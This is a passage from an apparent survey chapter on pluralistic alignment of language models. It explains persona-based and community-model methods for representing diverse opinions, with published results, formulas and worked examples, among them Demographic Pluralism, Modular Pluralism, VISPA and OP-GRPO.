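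This gives a builder a short list of personas based on real judgments, and the builder could weight each one in the mixture by the number of raters who fit it. The profiles also show when demographics are the wrong way to divide people. On OpinionQA, the clusters largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the encoder's input didn't include anyone's politics. On the toxicity data, the clusters cut across every demographic group and separated people with a high tolerance for offensive language from those with a low tolerance.

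A set of profiles can also predict where people will disagree. The researchers had the decoder rate new items as 100 different people and calculated how often any two would agree. Predicted agreement rose with real agreement but explained less than 20% of its variation, partly because only about five real people had rated each item. Each profile is also a guess, since different values can lead to the same ratings.

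### Building a population from public statistics

Often a builder has no past answers from anyone. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimate a country's answers to a survey question from public population statistics alone. Their method takes five steps:

1. **Choose the attributes.** The method always uses age and gender. A language model then decides which of education, religion and ethnicity matter for the question.
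2. **Form the groups.** A program lists every combination of the attributes and multiplies their national shares to get each group's weight. It drops combinations with zero weight, a language model removes those it finds implausible, and the program rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1.
3. **Write the perspectives.** For each group, a model invents one typical person and then several different views that such a person might hold on the question.
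4. **Get the answers.** A model reads each view with the survey question, and the program records the probability it gives to each option.
5. **Combine them.** The program averages the answers within each group and then across groups.

In one example, Belgians answer whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. The method chooses education and religion as the extra attributes and keeps 29 groups. Working-age Christian men with higher education make up about 11% of the population. The views written for them include that Germany dominates smaller states and that its influence is about right. A typical question in the full test had 16 groups and 44 views.

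The last step can use any of three sets of weights. Population weighting uses the w_g from step 2. Equal weighting gives each of the n groups a weight of 1/n. Inverse weighting gives each group a weight of (1 − w_g)/(n − 1), which gives slightly more weight to smaller groups.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 28,763 combinations of country and question from GlobalOpinionQA. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the real survey answers, where lower is better. Modular Pluralism, an earlier system, combines models trained on text from different communities.

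| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the country | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
| Ask for several viewpoints before the answer | 0.391 | 0.481 | 0.389 | 0.423 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
| Demographic Pluralism, population weights | 0.288 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.284 |
| Demographic Pluralism, equal weights | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |

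The new method did best with all four models. With three of them, simply telling the model to consider several viewpoints first did worse than naming the country.

Averaging dozens of answers spreads probability across the options, which can lower the distance even if the personas are poor. Two of the researchers' checks suggest this isn't the whole explanation. On questions where one option had more than 60% support, the method still had the lowest distance, and its predictions were about as concentrated as those of the other methods. The researchers also used the original survey records to work out the real answers of 79% of the groups. With Qwen2.5-7B, writing several views per group instead of one reduced the average distance within groups from 0.381 to 0.267, so the improvement didn't come only from errors cancelling in the national total. But many of these groups are small, so their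 survey answers probably contain a lot of sampling noise.

Equal weights beat population weights, which is odd because the formula for the mixture calls for population weights. The researchers found that larger groups tended to have larger errors, so population weighting relied most on the worst estimates. They don't know why, and they don't recommend equal weights as a general rule. In the Belgian example, the smallest group makes up about 0.016% of the population, but equal weighting gives it 1/29, or 3.4%. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that splitting one group into two can double its influence without anyone's opinion changing. Inverse weights are nearly equal when there are many groups (between 3.2% and 3.6% each in Belgium), which explains why inverse and equal weighting performed almost identically.

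The second step has two weaknesses. Multiplying the national shares assumes that attributes such as religion and education are independent. The language model is supposed to remove the unrealistic groups that result, but it can also remove groups that exist. In the Belgian example, it kept working-age Muslims with secondary education or less, but no Muslims with higher education. Multiplying the shares would put working-age Muslim men with higher education at about 1% of the population, more than several of the groups it kept. Wu and colleagues warn that the filter can exclude valid minority groups.

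The choice of model for writing personas also matters. When the researchers replaced Mistral-7B with the much larger Qwen3-32B, the distance rose from 0.268 to 0.279 on the full set of questions and from 0.255 to 0.310 on a subset about health and the environment. They see this as evidence that the structure of the method matters more than rich writing. But the second increase is over 20%, which suggests that not every capable model will work well.

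### Training a model on community names

A developer can train a model to use information about people instead of describing them in a prompt. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) did this in *ComPO* with subreddits, the communities that make up Reddit. Members vote comments up or down, so a liberal and a conservative community can favor different answers to similar questions. The researchers collected about 1.4 million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits. They counted a comment as preferred if it received at least twice as many upvotes as the other despite being posted later, because earlier comments have more time to collect votes.

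Standard training learns P(y | x), the probability of an answer given the question. ComPO puts the name of the subreddit, r, before the question and learns P(y | x, r). The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the preferred answers, then applied DPO to the preference pairs. For comparison, they trained a second model the same way without the subreddit names.

GPT-4 judged which answer would get more upvotes in the given subreddit. It chose ComPO's answer over the comparison model's in 55% of cases on gender and sexuality, 60% on politics and 62% on history. When ComPO received a random subreddit's name, its answers beat those it gave with the right name only 41–48% of the time. Human raters preferred ComPO in 46.5% of cases and the comparison model in 37.1%; the rest were ties. The gap was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. But 42% of the raters were new to the community they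 were judging, so they were predicting other people's votes rather than giving their own.

The name helped less when the question made the community easy to guess. When the user is unknown, the wording of a question can provide some of the missing information, but acting on a wrong guess makes the answer worse.

These results don't show what ComPO does when the name is missing, as it would be for an unknown user. The comparison model was never given names, so it isn't the same as ComPO with an empty field. In the value-profile study, the decoder without rater information was also a separate model. Kumar and colleagues found that adding names to models trained without them brought no improvement and sometimes produced garbled text. A blank field might be just as unfamiliar to a model that has always been given a name.

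A developer could prepare the model for unknown users by leaving the field blank in some training examples. A decoder that predicts ratings would then learn how ratings vary across all raters, which is useful for distributional pluralism. A model trained with DPO, however, would go back to learning one answer from everyone's pooled preferences, with the raters' identities as hidden context again. A developer who wants several viewpoints would do better to run such a model once for each community and combine the answers. This could produce a range of views, but it wouldn't reliably show how common each view is, because subreddits overlap and their members don't resemble the public.

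### Exaggerated and missing differences

A persona can make a group's answers too extreme, which researchers call caricature, or make different groups sound alike, which they call flattening. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure both. For each survey question, they average the answer shares of all the countries and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country and that average. The mean over all countries and questions is the cultural divergence (CD). They then compare the model's figure with the one from real respondents:

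CDP = CD of the model's answers / CD of people's answers

A CDP of 100% means that countries differ as much in the model's answers as they do in reality. Above 100%, the differences are exaggerated, and below it they are understated. CDP grows roughly with the square of the differences, so when the researchers stretched every real difference between countries by a factor of 1.5, it rose to 231–254%.

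Four open models answered questions from the World Values Survey and a personality test, with 300 simulated people per country and three kinds of prompt. The last column gives the square root of CDP, a rough measure of the size of the differences.

| What the prompt contained | CDP | Differences compared with real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Only the country where the person was born and lives | 184–501% | 1.4 to 2.2 times as large |
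| A one-line persona that a model expanded into a profile | 44–99% | 0.7 to 1 times |
| A detailed profile with demographics, personality, beliefs and lifestyle | 14–59% | 0.4 to 0.8 times |

When given only a country, the models exaggerated national differences. Detailed profiles made them understate those differences, at least partly because the researchers drew the details from the same fixed list for every country, so a simulated Kenyan and a simulated German could easily have similar lives. Profiles based on each country's real population might reduce this problem.

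The detailed profiles flattened differences the most in all eight combinations of model and survey, but in six of them they also scored best on the usual measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence from real answers (lower is better). To see how little flattening affects this score, the researchers gave every country the same answers, the average of the real human ones. On the World Values Survey, this fake population had less than a tenth of the language models' median error, even though it contained no national differences. Demographic Pluralism also averages many detailed personas, so a builder who uses it to compare countries should measure both whether it preserves the differences between them and how closely it matches real answers.

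CDP can also miss errors, because it measures how much countries differ but not in which direction. In the example with the two halves of the city, a model that reverses the groups would have a CDP of 100% and a perfect total. Only comparing results within each group, or checking which group comes out higher, would reveal the mistake.

*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that fine-tuning brought every tested model closer to people's answers but consistently reduced the differences between cultural personas. Results may depend on the training target. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models trained on different targets, including national answer shares and subgroup answer shares, and found that models with a similar average match can differ greatly in how much their answers vary between groups.

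*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give the most common answer in each of 98 subgroups, such as Chinese Buddhists, among the World Values Survey's 2,012 respondents in Singapore. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, was right 57.4% of the time. Some of its errors may be due to noise in the survey data, since a subgroup's answer to a question counted if as few as 30 people had responded.

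The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers of 50 groups and tested them on 48 others. Accuracy on the new groups rose by 17.4% on average, and part of the gain carried over to free-text answers. But the new groups only combined familiar attributes in new ways. For example, a model had to answer for young Muslims after learning about young people and Muslims separately. The models were never tested on a religion they hadn't seen in training.

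Transfer was therefore fairly good on average but uneven. Before training, models were better at imitating young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. Training improved the average but widened the gaps between groups on measures that account for how far off an answer is. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) likewise found that the same amount of training helped some of its 13 demographic groups more than others. Tan and colleagues' training target also limits pluralism because it teaches the model only one answer per group. If 40% of Chinese Buddhists choose the most common option, the target leaves out the answers of the other 60%.

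### Personas for people who aren't in the room

The studies so far test how well personas predict survey answers. A group discussing a policy may need something less exact, such as a reminder of who is missing. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tried using personas this way at a three-day assembly where 19 university students discussed how to make their campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered and already cared about the subject, and staff and local residents were absent. At an earlier assembly, students had struggled to play such people convincingly.

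In a one-hour session, the students split into four groups and spent the first half drafting questions for a panel of experts while software transcribed the discussion. A language model then used the transcript to invent three people the decisions might affect, each with a job, income, political leaning and life story. Common choices were small business owners and the university's maintenance staff. The students picked one, read that person's objections and what they thought the discussion had missed, and debated whether to respond. The software could also suggest a question that person might ask the panel.

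The students strongly agreed that the exercise had started discussion about missing perspectives, and one called the result "blind spots on demand". Several liked the life stories because they made an abstract concern feel like a real person's problem. At least two of the four groups then proposed questions about the cost of green policies for small businesses. The suggested questions were less popular because some were vague or already on the students' lists.

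The students distrusted the idea that the personas represented anyone. One warned that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices" and wanted it to list missing points without inventing people to make them. One of the four facilitators suggested presenting the tool openly as role-play.

The students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them than they had before the assembly, but they had taken part in many other discussions by then, so the tool may not have caused the change. More importantly, the students themselves judged the personas. They could say whether a shop owner's objection was new to them, but not whether real shop owners would make it. The study is therefore fair evidence that personas can widen a discussion, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

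### When personas are good enough

Persona prompting is a reasonable way to find candidate viewpoints for an Overton answer. It needs no training, and a poor suggestion does little harm if someone removes it before a user sees it. The builder should ask for several views per persona, because limiting each group to one view hurt Demographic Pluralism more than any other simplification on the full set of questions. Someone then has to check that real people hold each view, using surveys, public comments or members of the group. This check won't find views that the model never suggests, so the builder should also look for missing views in sources that people wrote.

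If the builder wants to say what a group thinks, or how many people hold a view, the personas need a numerical test. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) questions whether they capture the diversity within groups or only respond to surface cues. A change in the model's answers doesn't settle this, because a stereotype changes them too. Wu and Bodhwani suggest comparing the model's answers with and without the persona against the same human data:

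Δ_g = D(P₀, H_g) − D(P_g, H_g)

P₀ is the share of the model's answers that goes to each option without the persona, and P_g is the same share with the persona. H_g is the share of the group's real answers that goes to each option, and D is any measure of distance. A positive value means the persona brought the model's answers closer to the group's.

Suppose that people in the suburbs answer the question about the city centre 20% "yes", 30% "yes, with exemptions" and 50% "no". Without a persona, the model answers 50/30/20, a total variation distance of 0.3 from the suburban answers. With a suburban persona, it answers 0/10/90, a distance of 0.4, so Δ is −0.1. The persona moved the model's answers in the right direction but too far, leaving them further from real suburban opinion than the default answers.

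The test should include questions on which groups agree, because a model that invents differences there is stereotyping. In Tan and colleagues' data, every subgroup had the same most common answer on 49 of the 214 questions. The builder should also reword the persona to check whether the results hold, and report results for each group as well as the total.

All this requires human answers from the same groups to at least some similar questions. A builder who has those answers can use personas to estimate answers to new questions, as long as the builder reports the errors found on the old questions with the estimates. Without them, the builder can still use personas to suggest viewpoints, but shouldn't attach percentages to those viewpoints.

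## Combining models trained on different communities

A persona prompt relies on what a single model has learned about a group, and if it has learned little, it will produce stereotypes. Developers can instead train a separate small model on each community's writing and have a larger model draw on all of them. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, which later work uses as its standard comparison.

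The community models are six copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, each fine-tuned on a different collection of text. Three were trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and three on social media posts with the same leanings. The main model, which writes the final answer, can be much larger, and can even be a commercial model that the builder can't retrain.

### Three ways to use the comments

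Suppose a resident asks whether the city should close its centre to cars. Each community model writes a comment of up to 512 fragments of text, and the next step depends on the aim:

1. **Merging, for an Overton answer.** The main model receives the question with all six comments and writes one answer. If one comment is about air quality, another about lost trade and a third about disabled drivers, the answer should include all three.
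2. **Selecting, for steerable pluralism.** The resident has asked for the case against closure. The main model picks the comment that best reflects that view, perhaps the one from right-leaning social media, and bases its answer on it.
3. **Averaging, for distributional pluralism.** The main model answers the question six times, each time after reading a different comment. The system records the probabilities of the possible answers, dᵢ, and combines them as d = Σ wᵢdᵢ, the same weighted mixture that a builder can use with personas. By default, every weight is 1/6.

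Here is the averaging step with invented figures:

| Comment from | Yes | With exemptions | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Left-leaning social media | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Centrist news | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Centrist social media | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Right-leaning news | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Right-leaning social media | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Average | 47% | 28% | 25% |

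The residents' real shares are 50/30/20, so the total variation distance is only 0.05, although no single community model comes that close.

### Measuring coverage by entailment

To score the merged answers, Feng and colleagues had to detect which viewpoints each one contained. They took 3,132 situations from ValuePrism, along with its short explanations of how each value applies. They used a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one text implies another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither.

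For an answer with sentences s₁ to sₙ and a value with explanation e, the rule is:

covered(e) = 1 if entailment is the most probable verdict on (sᵢ, e) for at least one sentence, otherwise 0

Coverage is the share of a situation's values that pass, averaged over all situations. If the explanation is "disabled people need to be able to reach the centre", "any ban must still let disabled residents get into the centre" should pass, but "a ban would affect some residents" should fail because it is too vague.

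This measure rewards length, since every extra sentence is another chance of a match. A sentence that combines three arguments may match none of them. The score doesn't fall if the answer includes viewpoints that nobody holds, so it doesn't measure validity. The score also depends on the inference model. When Feng and colleagues tried a different one on ChatGPT's answers, Modular Pluralism still came first, but it scored higher with the base model than with the fine-tuned one (65% against 55%), the reverse of their main result.

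### The original results

The main models were Llama 2, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), all from 2023 or early 2024, so the figures are dated. Modular Pluralism raised coverage from 17% to 29% with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 19% to 36% with the 70-billion version. With Llama 3 8B, coverage was 21% when the researchers asked directly, 31% when they told the model to reflect diverse values, and 39% with Modular Pluralism. The smallest Llama 2 did slightly worse with Modular Pluralism, perhaps because merging six texts was too hard for it.

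Five people also compared 100 pairs of ChatGPT answers and chose the answer in each pair that better reflected pluralistic values. Modular Pluralism's win rate was 45.8% higher than that of the strongest alternative, simply instructing the model to reflect diverse values. With GPT-4 as the judge, the difference was 16.5%.

For national opinion, the researchers used GlobalOpinionQA and measured the average Jensen–Shannon distance from the survey answers (lower is better):

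| Main model | Asked directly | Told to reflect diverse values | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 0.322 | 0.337 | 0.286 |
| ChatGPT, fine-tuned | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.316 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.329 | 0.317 | 0.274 |
| ChatGPT, base | 0.360 | 0.335 | 0.274 |

The improvement was largest for the United States (26%) and smallest for Nigeria (9%), which fits the mostly American training text.

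Part of the improvement comes from averaging itself, which makes an overconfident model less certain. That helps when people disagree but can hurt when they agree. On moral dilemmas without an agreed answer, Llama 3 8B's distance from an even split fell from 0.39 to 0.33. On dilemmas with an obvious answer, its distance from that answer doubled, though only from 0.012 to 0.024.

### Health questions

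In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested whether these gains extend to health, where people disagree about matters such as vaccination, organ donation and end-of-life care. They filtered existing datasets, including ValuePrism and the opinion surveys, down to 13,601 situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions. Human checkers agreed that about 80% of a sample concerned health.

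Telling the model to reflect diverse values gave higher coverage than Modular Pluralism with all eight fine-tuned main models. Asking directly, with no special instruction, also gave higher coverage than Modular Pluralism with seven of them. ChatGPT covered 27% of the values when asked directly, 32% with the instruction and 18% with Modular Pluralism.

Answer length explains some of this. ChatGPT's merged answers averaged 5 sentences, compared with 12 for its answers to the plain instruction. Modular Pluralism has higher coverage per sentence with six of the eight models, but this measure favors short answers because later sentences tend to repeat earlier points. Human judges also rated Modular Pluralism more favorably than GPT-4 did, but in both sets of ratings the plain instruction still did better against it than any other method did.

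Selecting a comment also worked poorly for steering, where Shetty and colleagues got their best results by prompting the main model alone. Averaging did better, and on moral questions about health it came closest to the target shares with four of the eight fine-tuned models.

### Replacing the community models

If models trained on news and social media give comments that don't suit a health question, a builder can generate more relevant ones. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) replaces the six trained models with six personas, which DeepSeek-R1 writes for each question. Each persona has a name, core value, ethical framework, right or duty, emotion and role. One example is a "Public Health Steward" who values collective wellbeing and reasons as a utilitarian. Qwen2.5-7B then comments as each persona, and the main model merges, selects or averages as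 before.

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, start from values instead of people. An inference model scores 31 values for their relevance to the question and keeps the top six. For each of them, the system makes Llama 3 8B write a comment while altering its activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text:

ĥ = h + λv

Here h is the original activation, v is a direction associated with the value, and λ is the strength of the push. To find v, the researchers collected pairs of texts that describe the same scenario but take opposite stances on the value, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish their activations. The system uses the smallest λ at which the classifier detects the value with high confidence. It writes six separate comments because pushing in several directions at once weakens the effect of each.

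The table gives each method's coverage on VITAL's health situations, using the fine-tuned main models that all three studies tested.

| Main model | Asked directly | Told to reflect diverse values | Modular Pluralism | Role personas | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8% | 22.9% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 35.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4% | 33.0% | 14.8% | 22.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9% | 27.4% | 24.5% | 25.4% | 30.7% |
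| Gemma 7B | 38.6% | 40.6% | 22.2% | 30.2% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4% | 34.4% | 22.3% | 44.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3% | 29.4% | 25.1% | 42.7% | 37.9% |
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 21.1% | 34.9% |

Both new systems beat Modular Pluralism with every model. Their papers leave out the third column, the plain instruction, which is harder to beat. VISPA beats it with all seven models, but by less than four points with five of them. The personas beat it with only three models, and one of those results is doubtful because Zhong and colleagues also report 25.5% for Qwen2.5 14B in what appears to be the same set-up.

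It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from having several perspectives. With Qwen2.5 7B as the main model, the score was 38.0% with one persona, 43.7% with three and 44.3% with six. In VISPA, six randomly chosen values did only about two points worse on average than the six most relevant ones. Choosing relevant values mattered more for matching shares of opinion, where it reduced the distance to the target shares from 0.28 to 0.18 with Llama 2 7B.

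Outside health, with Llama 2 13B as the main model, Zheng and colleagues report coverage of 30.3% for VISPA, 30.0% for the personas and 22.2% for a rerun of Modular Pluralism. But Feng and colleagues originally reported 29.4% for Modular Pluralism with the same main model, which would make the three systems almost equal. Modular Pluralism does not seem to have gained much from newer main models. With Qwen3-14B, it scored level with a prompted GPT-5.4 and below single models trained for the task in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026).

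### A community without a model

Merging can't restore a viewpoint missing from the comments. For a health question about donating a kidney when you have only one, Shetty and colleagues found that the merged answer left out personal autonomy and religious belief, and that none of the six comments had mentioned either. A better main model would have helped only if it had added these points itself.

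In the original study, about a third of the sentences in the final answers did not follow from any comment. The main model added these from its own defaults, which the community models were meant to go beyond.

Views that appear in the comments are often lost in the merge. Feng and colleagues found that only 51% of comments were reflected in the final answer. On VITAL, the six comments together covered 48% of the reference values, but the merged answers covered only 15–25%. The true loss is probably smaller, since six comments contain many more sentences than one answer and longer text tends to score higher on this measure. A builder should still score the comments before trying to improve the merge, because that shows whether the comments contained the viewpoints in the first place.

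VISPA has a similar gap. For a situation about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies, the reference list includes property rights and environmental protection, but VISPA selected benevolence, harmfulness, justice, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and achievement. Adding a value to the pool doesn't guarantee that the system will use it. Ubuntu, an African ethic of shared humanity, was among the 31 values but reached the top six in less than 1% of the situations used to test Overton answers.

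### One view split between two models

Equal weights create the opposite problem. Suppose the builder divides the right-leaning social media posts between two forums and trains a model on each. Both give the same answers as the old model, 10/20/70. With seven models weighted equally, the average shifts from 47/28/25 to 41/27/31. Opposition to closure rises six points although no resident has changed their mind, and the distance from the residents' real shares more than doubles, from 0.05 to 0.11.

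Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones. In an example from *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a group is choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant, and adding a second, very similar Chinese restaurant can change the outcome. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) restates the formal definition, under which options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether an option outside the set of clones wins.

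This problem mostly affects merging, because when a single comment is selected, a second copy adds no new option. If each comment has an independent 51% chance of leaving a trace in the merged text, a view that appears in two comments has a 76% chance.

The simplest fix is to have the two forum models share the old model's weight, at 1/12 each, which restores the original average. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) generalizes this by making items that are close together, by some measure of distance, share part of their weight. A builder could apply this to comments that make similar points. But sharing weight would be wrong for distributional pluralism if the two forums really had twice as many members as the other communities, because the weights should then follow the number of people rather than the number of distinct views.

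Population weights are also difficult to set because the six default communities overlap. The same person may read left-leaning news and post on social media. Feng and colleagues suggest weighting by the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents, which would avoid the overlap if the builder trained one model for each group.

### The cost of running and adding models

Feng and colleagues estimate that six 7-billion-parameter models add about 10% to the computation of a 405-billion-parameter main model, since 6 × 7 / 405 ≈ 0.10. This is too low for some uses because it leaves out the computation needed to read six comments, and averaging requires running the main model six times. If the main model also has 7 billion parameters, the community models alone multiply the computation by seven. VISPA needs no community models, but on the researchers' older hardware it took about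 7 seconds to choose the values and another 37–46 seconds to write the comments. Telling a model to reflect diverse values adds almost no computation, so a builder should try that first and add other models only if they clearly improve on it.

The strongest reason to use separate models is that a builder can fix a specific gap without retraining anything else. When Feng and colleagues added a model trained on descriptions of Asian cultures, the distance from survey answers in Japan and India fell by 5%. Adding an African model reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by 7%. Results for other countries held steady in both cases. Mixing political and cultural models also raised ChatGPT's coverage from 29% to 38%, although the cultural models made it worse at imitating American survey respondents.

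Each new model needs enough text from its community, which is hard to find for small groups or for combinations such as young rural Muslims. The people who post online may also differ from the rest of their community. A model trained on a hateful forum is just as easy to add, so the builder still has to decide which communities belong in the answer.

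## Training one model to cover many viewpoints in a single answer

In the health tests, telling a model to reflect diverse values usually covered more viewpoints than merging comments from six community models, so one model might be enough to produce an Overton answer. How much extra training it would need depends on how ordinary chatbots already answer contested questions.

### What ordinary fine-tuning already does

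Fine-tuning makes a model's answers to the same question more alike. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the variety in viewpoints remains, because a fine-tuned model combines in one answer several viewpoints that a base model would give in separate answers.

They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 yes-or-no questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, mostly from online forums. Each model answered every question five times. To measure how alike two answers were, the researchers divided the number of word stems found in both by the number found in either. On the yes-or-no questions, this similarity was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, whose answers were also about 11 times as long.

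GPT-4 then sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no". The chat model presented both sides far more often, so its Overton pluralism was higher. Its five answers to a question usually fell into the same category, so its distributional pluralism was lower. If five residents asked the base model about closing the city centre to cars, some would probably get a yes and others a no. If they asked the chat model, they would all get much the same text, with arguments for and against.

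Fine-tuning could still have removed something useful. One test of this used GPT-4 to rate how fully a chat answer covered the content of each base answer, and how helpful the base answer was. When the chat answer left a lot out, the base answer was usually unhelpful. This is reassuring, but it relies on GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness. GPT-4 is itself fine-tuned, and it may rate an unusual viewpoint lower for the same reason that the chat model omits it.

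Lake and colleagues also got the base model to imitate the chat model without any training, by giving it examples of the chat model's answers and a summary of the chat model's answer to the current question. On the open-ended questions, the best of five imitations was about as close to a chat answer as chat answers were to each other (0.33 against 0.34). They conclude that fine-tuning brings out behaviour the base model already had. The summary contained much of the answer's content, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model would have found the same viewpoints without it. But if the conclusion is right, a builder can't expect ordinary fine-tuning to add viewpoints that the base model lacks.

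The category "both" is a low bar for pluralism, because an answer can reach it with one argument on each side and never mention, for example, a closure with exemptions for disabled drivers. It can also reward false balance, since one of the questions is about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) similarly argues that survey-style tests hide how much a model leaves out because they reduce perspectives to aggregated labels. Comparing the chat model with the base model also can't reveal a viewpoint that both of them lack.

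Later work supports part of the argument. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models gave balanced answers to questions without a consensus, but often took a side when judging other answers. For example, studies have mixed results on whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, but models defaulted to "no". This is a problem for research on pluralism, which often uses models as judges.

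Balancing two sides can also leave out whole regions of opinion. *POW* (2025) gave models tasks designed to reveal their political positions indirectly. Most models seemed unable to express views that a popular political quiz classifies as authoritarian left or liberal right.

Some requests can't be answered with several viewpoints at once. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) measured how much of the range of people's answers to creative tasks was covered by other people's answers and by models' answers. When the task was to think of uses for an object, other people's answers covered 67% of the range and models' answers covered only 27%. Longer answers don't make up for that loss when each user wants a single idea or story.

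### Asking for several perspectives

The easiest way to get more viewpoints into an answer is to ask for them. Fu and colleagues tried two prompts on four small open models. The plain prompt asked for a one-paragraph analysis of a topic, while the explicit prompt asked for a detailed, balanced discussion in several paragraphs, covering historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints. An inference model then scored, from 0 to 100, how strongly each answer implied the viewpoints on a reference list for that topic.

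The explicit prompt raised the average score by 4 to 11 points, for example from 21.0 to 27.3 with Qwen3-8B. Some of this gain probably came from longer answers, because only the plain prompt limited the answer to one paragraph. Qwen2.5-3B's answers averaged 162 fragments of text with the plain prompt, while Llama 3.2 3B's averaged 806 with the explicit one.

The explicit prompt is also a questionable way to ask for viewpoints. "Economic" and "historical" are angles on a topic, and people who disagree can share an angle. An economic paragraph about the city centre could describe lost trade, new trade or both. The reference lists contain values, rights and duties, such as a right to leisure, which the prompt doesn't mention. A prompt that asked for those, or for the positions residents take, might have scored higher. A builder should try several wordings and compare answers of similar length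 before deciding that prompting isn't enough.

### How OP-GRPO trains a model for coverage

Fu and colleagues developed OP-GRPO (Overton Pluralistic Group Relative Policy Optimization) to train a single small model to give many viewpoints without being asked. Few other methods have this aim. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed work published up to October 2026 and assigned it to different kinds of pluralism. Only 4 of the 38 assignments are to Overton pluralism, and OP-GRPO is the only training method among those 4.

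The training data come from ValuePrism's lists of values, rights and duties. These lists often make the same point twice, for instance as a right to property and as a duty not to steal. A small model flagged pairs of similar explanations, and Qwen3-14B judged each flagged pair three times. If it judged at least twice that the two had the same meaning, the researchers removed one of them. More than half of the 31,028 situations contained a repeat. The researchers dropped any situation left with fewer than three viewpoints. Where three or four remained, Qwen3-14B wrote new ones to bring the total to five, and people reviewed and lightly edited the additions. The share of situations without repeats rose from 48% to 91%.

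Next, Qwen3-14B turned the viewpoints into 16,000 example answers. Each example first lists one viewpoint per line, in the form "In the perspective of personal freedom, ...", and ends with a prose summary for the reader. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples taught the small models this format. The later reward mainly scores the list, because a program can compare it with the reference viewpoints line by line.

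That comparison needs a measure of whether two sentences express the same viewpoint. A sentence transformer is a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, so that a program can calculate how similar two sentences are. Standard versions are easily misled by shared words. "Drivers have a right to reach the centre" and "residents have a right to a quiet centre" may look alike, although they support opposite policies. The researchers therefore fine-tuned one on 15,328 sets of three sentences: a viewpoint a, a rewording p, and a different viewpoint n. Training reduces the quantity

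m + s(a, n) − s(a, p)

where s is the similarity of two sentences and m is a fixed margin. The aim is for the rewording to be more similar to the original than the different viewpoint is, by at least m.

A program then matches the model's viewpoints with the reference viewpoints. Before comparing them, it masks common words from the question, such as "city" and "cars", because they make every pair look similar. It accepts the most similar pair if the similarity is at least 0.70, removes both sentences, and repeats until no remaining pair passes. If an answer has two lines about exhaust fumes, only one can count towards the reference viewpoint about air quality.

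To test the matching, the researchers paraphrased some reference viewpoints and checked whether the program recovered every pair correctly. It did in 94.4% of tests, compared with 72.8% for a standard sentence transformer without one-to-one matching and 81.6% for the best language model they tried, which took 16 times as long. These tests are easier than the real task, because a paraphrase is closer to the reference than a model's own wording. The researchers also appear to have chosen the 0.70 threshold by its score on the same kind of test, so accuracy during training is probably lower.

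### Calculating the reward

The reward for an answer has three parts:

R = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

The matching rule gives coverage. Uniqueness is the number of distinct viewpoints in the answer divided by the total number it lists. An answer can earn up to 0.2 for format by using the two-part layout and the standard sentence form, and by repeating the viewpoints' names in the summary.

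Suppose the reference list for the city centre has six viewpoints. An answer lists five, of which two make the same point, and it matches four of the references. If the format is perfect, the reward is

1.5 × 4/6 + 0.3 × 4/5 + 0.2 = 1.00 + 0.24 + 0.20 = 1.44

This assumes the two similar lines are worded differently enough to avoid a separate penalty for near-duplicates. That penalty would cancel the format reward and leave 1.24.

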